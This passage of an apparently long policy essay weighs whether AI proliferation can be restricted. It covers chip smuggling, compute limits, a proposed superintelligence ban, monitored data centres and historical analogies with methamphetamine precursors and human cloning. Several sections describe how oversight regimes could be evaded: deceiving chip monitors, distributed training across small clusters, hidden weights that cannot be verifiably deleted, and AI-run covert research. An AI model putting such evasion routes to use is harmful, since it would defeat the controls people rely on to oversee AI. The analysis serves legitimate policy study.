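Distillation is another way round a shortage of chips. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output to offset the chip controls. But American companies have improved their defences against distillation, and one of Reuters's sources said this had helped delay GLM-5.5. Chip controls and these defences reinforce each other, because a developer short of chips wants to distil more, and one that can't distil needs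 more chips to reach the same performance.

### Smuggled and Chinese-made chips

The controls on physical chips leak badly. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that smugglers had brought the computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of the country's total. If that is right, smuggling increased China's stock by about half.

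Some of the evidence comes from customs records. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) found that China reports 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan says it ships there, because China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records the first country it goes to. A server that travels from Taiwan through Malaysia therefore appears in China's figures as Taiwanese. Some of these servers are ordinary ones that need no licence, but shipments from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, which suggests AI hardware. *No Red Flags* estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that reached China use more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity in total.

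Prosecutors have recovered little of this. When the United States broke up the $160 million smuggling network that Gomes cites, it seized just over $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*.

Even so, China has far less computing power than the United States. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's leading AI computing power at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, and that their share had fallen over time. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad, and estimates a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million), or about 14% of a world total of 20 million. Rented chips make up a large part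 of China's total, so the November rule could matter more than another raid on smugglers.

American companies have spent so heavily on data centres that China's share might have fallen even without the controls. But Chinese buyers would hardly pay smugglers and rent processors in Indonesia if they could buy all they wanted from Nvidia, so the controls must be restricting supply to some extent.

Critics usually reply that controls push China into making its own chips. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) think the tighter restrictions reduce access in the short term and give Beijing another reason to speed up domestic production. Alibaba is already using more chips of its own design. But Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only about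 1% in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. David Feith calculates in a paper for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's. Huawei's output is growing, but more slowly than Nvidia's. So far the controls have not created a rival that makes them pointless, though they may do so in the 2030s.

### The methamphetamine market after 1995

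The best evidence on whether leaky controls reduce actual harm comes from outside AI. By the 1990s many people in the United States knew how to make methamphetamine, and no law could take that knowledge away. But they still needed a precursor, a chemical they could turn into the drug. In mid-1995 the government clamped down on suppliers of one precursor, ephedrine. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) measured what happened next, using data from California.

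| Measure | Change | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Back to its original level within four months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Near its earlier level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell by 50% | Near their earlier level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related treatment admissions | Fell by 35% | Near their earlier level within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell by 50% | Near their earlier level within 18 months |

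Use of the drug among arrestees also fell, by 55%. However, Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime, which The New Republic's *A Rare Evidence-based Dispatch From The Drug War* called odd.

The action's effects on health continued for more than a year after the four-month mark, when the price alone would have suggested that it had failed. If hospital admissions halved at once and then recovered steadily over 18 months, the action prevented about four and a half months' worth of admissions. The true figure may be higher, since use had been rising before the government stepped in.

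Later precursor controls did worse. Many American states restricted over-the-counter medicines that people could use to make methamphetamine. In *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (2013), Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg estimated that these laws reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36%, but found no evidence that they changed outcomes for the drug itself. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker studied laws that required a prescription for these medicines, and likewise concluded that such laws can close small laboratories without much effect on use, because production may move out of state.

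In the Czech Republic, where small producers had dominated the market, a precursor control seems to have changed who supplied methamphetamine. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* finds that organised crime became more involved after the regulation, with no clear improvement in non-fatal poisonings. In the terms of the worked example, the control removed many opportunists but left more of the market to sophisticated groups, which then caused much of the harm the opportunists would have caused.

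Supporters of restriction can cite the 1995 action as evidence that a control can work despite widespread know-how if people also need a scarce input. Critics can reply that the market adapted in only 18 months, and that later controls closed laboratories without reducing use. Both sides are right about the evidence. The controls differed mainly in whether users could get the drug from another supplier. The availability of other suppliers is also the weakness of Moonshot's data cuts.

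The comparison fits some AI controls much better than others. A methamphetamine producer uses up ephedrine and has to keep buying it, so an interruption in supply soon affects the drug market. Running a model does not use up its weights, so a criminal who downloaded Kimi K3 in July will still have it in ten years. Chips fall in between. A smuggled chip keeps working for years, so smuggled chips accumulate in a way that ephedrine does not, but a developer that wants to stay near the frontier has to keep acquiring more and better ones.

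### Setting the delay against its costs

A control whose effect fades may be worth keeping only for a time. In the first version of the worked example, attackers would do 2,000 units of harm a year. Suppose the control halves this at first, but its effect fades steadily to nothing over 18 months, roughly as the effect on hospital admissions did in California. It would prevent 750 units in all. If the control also causes the equivalent of 50 units of harm a month through lost business and blocked research, keeping it for the full 18 months would cause 900 units, more than it prevents. Dropping it after seven months would prevent about 470 units and cause 350. A government that can't predict how fast attackers will adapt should therefore set a date for reviewing the control and measure its effects before then.

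The November chip rule began to hurt businesses within weeks. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Supermicro told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order. Data centres that had signed Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips, while banks paused loans for related projects. The Business Times reports that Asian operators were looking for American customers instead, and that the rental price of an Nvidia B300 processor had fallen 7% since the end of October, to $7.19 an hour. Morrison Foerster adds that companies with several sites may have to separate the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest.

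Most of these costs fall on companies that were renting out computers openly, and some will never recover the money. The benefits, which are harder to see, are that Moonshot and Z.ai release models later than they otherwise would have, and that attacks therefore happen later or not at all. The value of a three-to-six-month delay, like the value of the lag itself, depends on how quickly defenders install fixes.

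## Whether the most dangerous systems can still be restricted

Moonshot's data cuts and the American chip rules slow the spread of existing capabilities. Some campaigners want to go further and stop anyone from building certain systems. They accept that nobody can recall Kimi K3, but argue that the greatest dangers come from systems that don't exist yet or that developers still keep on their own servers.

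In Chapter 8 of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) rejects the idea that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as a person at most mental work, is inevitable. The only known way to make it requires computations so large and expensive that "there is a sense in which not doing them is easy." Aguirre would prohibit some developments, chiefly runaway progress to superintelligence, and manage others, such as the powerful general systems that people already use. The spread of existing models shows how hard they are to manage, but it is weak evidence about whether governments could prohibit something nobody has built.

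*We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) argues that it is not too late to restrict the most dangerous systems, but that "the window to act is narrow, and it is closing." Restriction is still possible, on this argument, because the industry depends on so few companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, Nvidia designs most of them, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines TSMC uses to make them. Data centres are also hard to hide. They use as much power as small cities, and the Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates. In September Miotti urged governments to act now rather than wait for another warning shot.

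According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but could delay it until 2040. The nonprofit therefore accepts Bostrom's conjecture and disputes only the date.

### What the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would cover

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, defines superintelligence broadly. The term covers a system that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of tasks, could easily be modified to do so, or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would permanently ban all such systems.

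Sanders's proposed superintelligence ban would also pause work on any system trained with 10^25 or more arithmetic operations. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place, after which companies would need a charter to build or sell such systems (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). An H100 chip typically performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second in training, so 10,000 of them would take about a month to reach the limit.

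The futility version has little force against the pause, which stops training runs that have not happened. It has more force against another part of the bill. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of six "precursor" traits. One trait is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another concerns hacking. The sponsors said in September that current models can do both, so by their own description the bill would outlaw AI that laboratories already use.

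A ban on possession would also be hard to enforce once weights are published. The bill could make an American's copy of GLM-5.3 illegal, but it would not help the authorities find it. The sponsors could avoid this problem by applying the precursor rules only to systems trained after the law takes effect.

Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress soon, although some employees of leading AI companies support it (Cappelletti, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI. In Britain, more than 70 lawmakers asked the prime minister to back a similar ban, but the government answered that this was not the right approach (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026).

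### Many chips to train, a few to run

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives a technical reason to aim restrictions at future systems. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised processors (GPUs), but the finished model can run on a single cluster of a few. Even Kimi K3, which needs 20 H100 GPUs just to hold its weights, fits on between 1/500 and 1/5,000 of the number used in such training runs.

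That difference determines what an inspector has to find. An H100 chip draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment. At that rate, 100,000 chips need about 140 megawatts, which a power company would certainly notice. Twenty chips need about 28 kilowatts, which an office building can supply.

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers have drafted an international agreement to halt the development of more capable AI. The regime in *The Closing Window* follows that draft:

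- Governments prohibit training runs above a set amount of computing.
- Owners move all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, where devices check that nobody is using them for prohibited training.
- Governments track chip production, so that new chips go only to monitored sites.
- They restrict research that would undermine the limit, such as work on more capable general models or on training across scattered sites.
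- Countries verify one another's compliance.

People could keep using existing models, provided that none is "catastrophically dangerous". Barnett uses that term for models that could cause catastrophic harm directly, substantially help to build a system that could, or be modified to do either.

The chips themselves could do some of the monitoring. Aguirre notes that many phones already refuse to run unapproved software, and that similar features could make an AI chip report its location, connect only to listed chips, or stop working when a licence lapses. Barnett wants the next generation of chips to have location tracking that the owner cannot switch off, but concedes that the technology must advance well beyond prototypes before it can withstand an attack by a state.

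In *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion, Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, objects that no test separates a superintelligent system from an ordinary one, so a ban would have to stop all related research. A limit on training compute avoids this problem because an inspector can count operations without judging intelligence. But the limit will restrict some harmless models and miss any dangerous model that takes little compute to train.

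Kaplan also objects that a large data centre might be streaming films or processing shopping orders, and he is right that a satellite picture doesn't show what its computers are doing. But Barnett's regime relies more on tracking chips from the factory, and a film service has no need for 100,000 of Nvidia's best AI processors.

### How governments could lose the option

Most of *The Closing Window* is about how the objection could become true of future systems. Barnett lists, in four groups, 15 developments that would make restraint harder or impossible, and judges whether governments could reverse each one.

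| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Developers learn to deceive chip monitors | Governments lose track of existing chips; chip production spreads beyond their view | |
| Training limits | | Training across scattered sites becomes practical; research limits fail | Better algorithms cut the computing needed; new methods make the limit irrelevant |
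| Dangerous models | | | A developer trains one; its weights get out; one that can operate without people gets out |
| Politics | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspection; nobody punishes violations | Society comes to depend on AI; relations between the powers change | |

Three of the four reversible developments are political. According to Barnett, governments could still overcome lobbying and rivalry with China, which people often cite when they call a ban unrealistic. Better algorithms and copied weights are much harder to undo because they are information.

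The ratings are one researcher's judgement, and some are debatable. Barnett thinks the wide spread of AI hardware might be effectively irreversible, but chips wear out and fall behind newer ones. If governments gained control of new production, hidden chips would slowly lose their value, unlike a published algorithm, which can be used indefinitely.

For now most AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. This is of limited help, because the danger depends on how many chips are hidden, not on their share of the total. On Epoch AI's median estimate, the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 had more than six times the computing power that the larger of Barnett's training runs would need. Those chips are presumably spread among many buyers, though, and an ordinary training run needs its chips in one place.

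Distributed training would remove that obstacle by letting several small clusters train one model together, and both leading companies and smaller groups keep publishing research on it. Governments could respond by capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, monitoring smaller clusters, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Each step would monitor or restrict more ordinary computing, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's warning that nonproliferation would become draconian.

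Barnett admits that nobody can identify a point of no return in advance, and therefore recommends acting early. A critic could fairly object that this advice would apply in any year. The uncertainty also makes it hard to show that the time for restraint has passed.

### Algorithmic progress and a fixed limit

Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Ho and colleagues estimated that it halves every eight months, which is close to the bottom of that range.

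If a capability takes C operations today and the requirement falls r-fold each year, it will take C / r^t operations after t years. Over three years, the requirement falls 27-fold if r is 3 and 216,000-fold if r is 60.

| | Today | In three years, at 3-fold a year | In three years, at 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations for a system now at the Act's limit | 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^19 |
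| Chips for a run that now takes 100,000, in the same time | 100,000 | about 3,700 | fewer than one |

At the slow rate, an inspector would be looking for a medium-sized data centre, while at the fast rate a hobbyist could do the training on a single processor. A training run that takes 100,000 chips today would fit on eight after about 8.6 years at the slow rate, or 2.3 years at the fast rate. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of about eight chips.

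A limit on the computing used for training will stop working unless governments keep lowering it or slow the research that reduces how much computing is needed. Even if the computing needed for a given capability fell only 3-fold a year, it would fall nearly five-million-fold by 2040, the AI Futures Project's target date.

Limits on research could considerably slow the fall in the requirement. Scher informally guesses that criminal penalties, stigma and lost investment would cut work on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If it fell to 10%, and the yearly exponent of progress fell in proportion, the requirement would drop only 1.4-fold to 3.4-fold in three years. That is probably too hopeful, because the remaining researchers would pursue the best ideas first and AI could do some of the missing work. But some of the most important algorithmic advances show their full benefit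 only in very large training runs, so banning those runs would itself slow research.

Developers can also make a model more capable by running it for longer. GPT-5.3-Codex did better on hacking tasks when researchers gave it five times as many tokens. A limit on training doesn't prevent this. Barnett hopes that running a model long enough to make it dangerous would require clusters so large that governments would already be monitoring them.

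### Why nobody can prove that a model is gone

A government that fails to catch the training run could order the developer to delete the resulting model, but it would be hard to prove to another country that no copy survives. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Developers also routinely make copies during training, as they spread many instances of a model across different chips and save versions along the way.

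Even tamper-proof logs of every saved version would not prove that a model had been deleted. An attacker might reconstruct the weights from the physical signals a chip gives off as it works, and the developer could do this more easily than an outsider because it has the hardware in its own building. Somebody might also have stolen a copy before the inspectors arrived. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

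Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to watch for anyone running it as well as anyone training another. Barnett would start by surveilling the developer, and thinks such a model could very likely run on a cluster too small for the regime to monitor.

This is a weakness in the Act, which would have the new department supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Officials could wipe the servers they knew about and prosecute anyone caught with a copy, but they could not assure China that the United States had kept no copies. The pause is sounder because it would take effect before there were any weights to hide.

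### Holding back Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, which tested what a developer can achieve by restricting a finished model. Miotti's *We are closer to AI extinction than we think* described a model that could, on its own, find and exploit critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system. Miotti later cited General Joshua Rudd, head of the National Security Agency, as confirming that Mythos had breached nearly all of "our classified systems" within hours.

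Miotti campaigns for a ban, and Kaplan is sceptical. Kaplan suspects that many of the 10,000 flaws Mythos was credited with finding were the same few bugs appearing in different ways, and notes that the publicity suited Anthropic, which was planning to sell shares. Still, by July independent testers had seen the best closed models produce working attacks on about half of a set of recent Chrome vulnerabilities, so Anthropic had good reason for caution.

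Anthropic controlled who used Mythos, and outsiders could not download it as they had LLaMA. But holding it back did not stop others from training their own models, and GLM-5.3 came close to matching it about five months later. Anthropic also held back only briefly. In June it launched Fable 5, which Miotti calls a scaled-back version of Mythos, for the general public.

*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, says that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to stop or pause if their technology advanced faster than its safeguards, and that none has taken meaningful steps to keep that promise. This is a little unfair to Anthropic, which promised in 2023 to pause scaling "and/or delay the deployment of new models" and did delay a deployment, though it kept training more capable models. A company that stops alone loses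 the market to its competitors, so Miotti and the bill's sponsors want a rule that binds every company.

### Secret programmes

An obvious objection is that a state could sign an agreement and then build the forbidden system in secret. Scher, Barnett's colleague, agrees that secret data centres are the hardest problem. His paper lists 28 possible measures: eight against covert projects, twelve for laboratories that have declared themselves, five for monitored chips, and three to stop dangerous models and methods from spreading.

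Small experiments would escape nearly all of these controls. Scher cites a study by Barnett which found that developers made around half of the algorithmic advances behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. But ideas that work in small tests often fail in large ones, so a covert group would eventually want a big cluster. Scher proposes that inspectors review the code of training runs on monitored clusters for undisclosed methods. The group could then use its discoveries only on chips it had hidden.

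Hiding the staff may be harder. Perhaps tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, and a rival's intelligence service might notice if many of the best stopped publishing or changed jobs. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence work to be the most effective measures. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A government could also offer asylum to an informant's family. But reporting fraud at an American company is much safer than exposing a military programme in an authoritarian state, so the SEC's record may overstate how well such rewards would work.

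### AI systems that do the research

Automation weakens much of that reply. A project run by people needs experts and chips. Once AI can do the research, a project needs only the chips, and it may have no staff who could be interviewed or come forward. Scher thinks AI may be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect.

Reason reports that the evaluator METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research. The estimate suggests that some of these models may be close to meeting Barnett's definition of catastrophically dangerous, which includes models that substantially help to build a dangerous successor, though it doesn't show that they could continue the research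 without people.

Scher argues that inspectors can monitor AI systems far more closely than they can monitor people without violating anyone's rights. Scher also suggests that software could screen what the models are working on, or that chips could be restricted to running models on an approved list. These measures work only on chips that governments know about, and users might disguise forbidden research.

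Another answer is to keep new models from becoming good at AI research. An agreement might limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data and require a low score on tests of research ability. Scher acknowledges that testers can't currently determine the upper limit of what a model can do. Restricting training data may also be inadequate, since Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro kept most of its gain in hacking ability after the company removed the hacking data.

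The objection is stronger than the replies on this point, at least for the longer term. If a model able to do frontier research on its own became available for download, governments could no longer enforce research limits by watching people, and they could not recall the model. The replies therefore hold only if an agreement is in place before such a model is released.

### Countries that refuse inspection

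Objectors also doubt that the great powers would ever admit inspectors. President Donald Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that whoever wins superintelligence wins, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Barnett agrees that leaders are unlikely to accept intrusive inspections today.

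The reply is that governments have changed their minds about inspections before. Under the START treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors into nuclear sites despite deep distrust. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further on paper, allowing short-notice inspections of any facility in a member state, which the state cannot refuse. No state has ever used that power, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if one did. Where a government won't open a military site, others could learn something from satellite images, electricity supplies and records of chip sales.

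Supporters of a ban think governments would come to accept it out of self-interest. Browne (2026), in a commentary for the Royal United Services Institute in London, argues that no state has an interest in anyone developing a technology that nobody can control. This argument would persuade only leaders who believe superintelligence would be uncontrollable. A leader who expects to control it, as Trump's remarks suggest he does, also expects to gain enormously from it.

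This is also why Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, considers any treaty vulnerable to cheating. Manheim proposes that states publicly agree to make any state that cheats lose more than it gained, and adds that a future superintelligence might use the agreement as guidance on how to remedy the cheating. The threat should deter a state that fears being caught early. It would do much less to deter one that expected to finish building a superintelligence in secret, because other countries might then be unable to punish it, and nobody knows how the superintelligence would interpret the treaty.

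A government can prepare for an agreement without waiting for its rivals to accept one. Barnett recommends finding out where the chips are, keeping chipmaking equipment out of countries unlikely to allow inspections, and steering small buyers towards rented computing so that the hardware stays in a few large data centres. Developers would have to report dangerous capabilities to the government, and the law would protect employees who exposed violations. These measures would not halt AI development, and Barnett expects them to cost relatively little.

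## Human cloning: a prediction of inevitability that failed

People who doubt that advanced AI is inevitable often cite human cloning, which scientists, entrepreneurs and journalists around 2000 said nobody could stop. The Guardian's *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (2025), an opinion article by the journalist Garrison Lovely, points out that nobody has reproduced a human by cloning, although it has been technically possible for over a decade. The prediction has failed so far, but it is harder to establish that restrictions are the reason, because that requires showing that somebody would otherwise have cloned a person.

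### One lamb from 277 fused eggs

The Roslin Institute in Scotland announced Dolly the sheep on 22 February 1997. The University of Edinburgh's *The Life of Dolly* notes that scientists had already cloned a sheep from an embryo's cell in 1984. Dolly came from the cell of an adult, which people had thought impossible. If the same method worked in humans, someone could copy a person who was already alive, or who had died and left frozen tissue.

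Scientists call the method somatic cell nuclear transfer. They remove an egg's nucleus and replace it with the nucleus of a somatic (body) cell, which holds nearly all of that cell's DNA. Wilmut, Schnieke and colleagues (1997), in *Viable offspring derived from fetal and adult mammalian cells*, describe how they did this for Dolly the sheep. They grew cells from the udder of a six-year-old ewe and deprived them of nutrients for five days to stop them dividing. They then used electrical pulses to fuse each cell with an emptied egg and start the egg developing. After six days, they moved the embryos that had grown properly into surrogate mothers.

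The well-known figure of 277 attempts counts the eggs that fused with an udder cell. About 64% of the eggs tried fused, so the team started with roughly 434. Twenty-nine of the 277 became usable embryos, which the team put into 13 ewes. One ewe became pregnant. Cells from fetuses and embryos worked better, producing seven live lambs from 557 fused eggs, though one lamb died within minutes. Across all the experiments, 62% of the fetuses seen on early scans died before birth or disappeared from later scans, compared with an estimated 6% after natural mating.

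At Dolly's success rate, a clinic would need about 434 human eggs and 13 surrogate mothers to produce one baby. American egg donors typically receive around $5,000 per donation, according to The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States*. If each donation supplied ten eggs, the eggs alone would cost more than $200,000. A rich client could afford that, but few doctors would want to have to justify the lost pregnancies.

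### Predictions from 1998 to 2007

In January 1998 Richard Seed, a Chicago physicist who had worked on fertility treatments, said he would clone a human before Congress could ban it. The Los Angeles Times' *Scientist Announces Plans for the First Human Clone* reported that he claimed to have a team of doctors and four couples ready. In a passage Karpf quotes, Seed wrote in WIRED that March: "Cloning is inevitable. If I don't do it, someone else will." Andy Grove stated a similar rule about technology the same year. But the bioethicist Arthur Caplan dismissed Seed's chances in Time's *Cloning's Kevorkian*. According to the Center for Genetics and Society, a group that follows reproductive technology, Seed had neither the money nor a firm commitment from a doctor.

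More credible people made the prediction three years later. Kurzweil had no doubt that human cloning would happen soon (*Human Cloning is the Least of It*, 2001). WIRED's February 2001 cover story, Alexander's *(You)2*, announced that someone would clone a human within 12 months. It followed an anonymous molecular biologist who planned to clone a European businessman's dead son at a fertility clinic in an Asian country with no ban. Mark Sauer, a fertility doctor at Columbia University, told Alexander that someone, somewhere would do it. Michael Bishop, who ran the animal-cloning company Infigen, believed that someone already had, because it was "too bloody easy." Around the same time, the fertility specialists Panos Zavos and Severino Antinori promised a clone within two years (Hamilton College, *Race is on to clone the first human*, 2001).

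On 27 December 2002 Clonaid, a company founded by a religious sect that believes aliens created life on Earth, announced that the first human clone had been born the day before. The Los Angeles Times' *Human Clone Is Born, Company Claims* reported that the company did not present the mother or child, or any photographs, but promised DNA tests within about nine days. Clonaid never provided the tests and said the parents had refused them, according to PBS NewsHour's *Clonaid's Deadline Passes With No Proof of Human Clone* (2003). The journalist who had offered to arrange the tests gave up and said he could not rule out "an elaborate hoax". Antinori had also claimed, without proof, that a cloned boy was due in January 2003.

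The predictions continued anyway. In *Reproductive Cloning Could Be "Inevitable"* (Leahy, 2007), Brendan Tobin, a barrister who had co-written a United Nations University report on cloning, called human clones "absolutely inevitable". *Legal, ethical and moral dilemma of human cloning* (Lin, 2026) finds no scientific evidence that anyone has succeeded in producing one. Nobody can rule out a secret birth, but a simple comparison of the child's DNA with that of the person supposedly cloned would be strong evidence, and nobody has offered one in the quarter of a century since Bishop's remark.

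### A patchwork of bans

Ten days after the Dolly announcement, President Bill Clinton banned the use of federal money for cloning people. He also asked privately funded researchers to observe a voluntary moratorium (White House, 1997), which the biotechnology industry's trade body, BIO, supported in a letter, *Support of Voluntary Moratorium* (1997). In June, after a national commission had found cloning "unacceptably dangerous to the child", he sent Congress a bill to ban it.

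Congress never passed that bill or any other ban on human cloning. The House of Representatives voted for a ban in 2001, by 265 to 162, and again in 2003, but the Senate didn't act. Hardly any members wanted cloned babies, but they disagreed about whether scientists should be free to clone embryos for research and then destroy them, and neither side would accept the other's bill. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had claimed authority over any attempt to clone a human in a 1998 letter. According to The New Atlantis, researchers would have to apply for permission, and the agency would refuse permission on safety grounds. As of 2015, 17 states banned producing cloned children, and more than half the states had no cloning law.

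Other countries left gaps too. Pattinson and Caulfield (2004), in *Variations and voids*, surveyed 30 countries and found that seven had no national legislation, though they warned that this did not always mean cloning was unregulated.

| Country without a national cloning law in 2004 | What applied to reproductive cloning |
|---|---|
| China | Ministerial regulations prohibited it |
| India | Guidelines rejected it |
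| Ireland | The constitution might have prohibited it |
| Portugal | The country had ratified an international convention |
| United States | Some states prohibited it |
| Luxembourg | Nothing listed |
| Thailand | Nothing listed |

In 2001 France and Germany asked the United Nations for a treaty to close the gaps. The effort failed over the same dispute that had divided Congress. Langlois (2017), in *The global governance of human cloning*, explains that some states feared a ban only on cloning babies would endorse research cloning, while states that wanted the research could not accept a total ban. In 2003 a UN committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the question for two years. On 8 March 2005 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration instead, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. Britain voted against the declaration although it had made reproductive cloning illegal in 2001,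 so a vote against was not necessarily a vote for cloning babies.

BioEdge's *UN group calls for ban on cloned babies* reports that by 2007 about 50 UN members had laws against cloning and another 140 did not. There is still no binding worldwide ban. Some of the 140 had no laboratory that could do the work, but somebody with money could have hired experts and gone to Thailand. Leahy reports that Woo Suk Hwang, the South Korean scientist whose claims to have cloned human embryos collapsed, was said to be continuing his research there. The law alone therefore can't explain why there are no human clones.

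### From six cells to live monkeys

In 2001 the science was much further from a human clone than WIRED suggested. After Clonaid's announcement, the Miami Herald reported that scientists in Massachusetts had made cloned human embryos, but that none had grown beyond six cells. It was 2013 before Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team in Oregon cloned human embryos that developed far enough to yield embryonic stem cells, which can turn into any tissue in the body. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Cryopreserved Human Oocytes and Cord Blood Cells*, made such cells by cloning with frozen eggs, which are easier to store and supply than fresh ones.

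Monkeys are a better guide than stem-cell lines to the difficulty of cloning a child, and cloning them proved hard. Mitalipov's group announced in 2010 that a cloned rhesus monkey fetus had developed a heartbeat, but the pregnancy had ended after 81 days. In 2018 Chinese researchers produced two live cloned cynomolgus macaques, and in 2019 five more from a gene-edited animal, according to *Embryo-Engineered Nonhuman Primate Models*. They needed chemical and genetic treatments that help the egg reset the adult cell's DNA. Even with these treatments, *Reprogramming mechanism dissection and trophoblast replacement application*, published in January 2024, puts the live-birth rates in the two experiments at only 2.5% and 1.5%. It also mentions an earlier rhesus clone that survived for less than 12 hours, and links such failures particularly to defects in the tissues that support the fetus, such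 as the placenta.

Work on cloning primates continues. *Derivation of embryonic stem cells from cloned blastocysts* (November 2025) describes stem cells from cloned embryos of marmosets, a kind of monkey. Lovely's "over a decade" presumably counts from 2013, when human embryos were cloned. The macaques cloned in 2018 are stronger evidence that a cloned baby is possible, but they also suggest that dozens of embryos would fail for each baby born.

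### Law, careers, danger and demand

Karpf attributes the failure of the prediction to institutions and to the difficulty of science. His example is a 1998 WIRED short story in which biologists at the University of Pennsylvania secretly clone a child. He calls their behaviour "wildly unrealistic" because a whole team would have to deceive the university's ethics board and falsify its annual reports. The university would dismiss everyone involved, and the junior researchers would never work in science again. He adds that basic research needs equipment, critical colleagues and years of funding, which has to be public because private investors avoid projects whose chances of success they cannot estimate.

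Alexander's article was written to show that cloning was inevitable, but it contains good evidence that disapproval deterred researchers. The anonymous biologist expected his university to fire him if his plans became public. Fertility doctors said that public hostility, more than the FDA, kept them from trying. Jamie Grifo of New York University had moved nuclei between eggs to treat infertility, which is close to cloning. His university was uneasy, and he stopped after a senior federal health official called, even though his clinic was paying for the work itself. Relias Media's *Twinning/cloning laws are more regulated elsewhere* quotes a similar argument from the researcher Bonnicksen, who thought that withholding federal money marked research as unworthy and made most scientists cautious.

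These pressures could not reach everybody. The National Research Council's *Scientific and Medical Aspects of Human Reproductive Cloning* (2002) found that the groups promising a clone used private money, worked outside universities and would probably operate abroad. But they weren't very good at cloning. Clonaid told a supposed customer that it could use cells from a blood sample, which Alexander describes as a poor source. Institutions seem to have kept most capable scientists away, and the work was too difficult for the people institutions could not control, though neither barrier would necessarily have been enough alone.

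Some people wanted clones and had the money to pay for them but could find no competent supplier, which counts against the rival explanation that hardly anyone wanted one. Sauer said that people asked him for a clone every week. Randolfe Wicker, a New York shopkeeper who campaigned for cloning, had $350,000 to spend on copies of himself, and Clonaid claimed that a couple would pay $500,000 to clone their dead baby.

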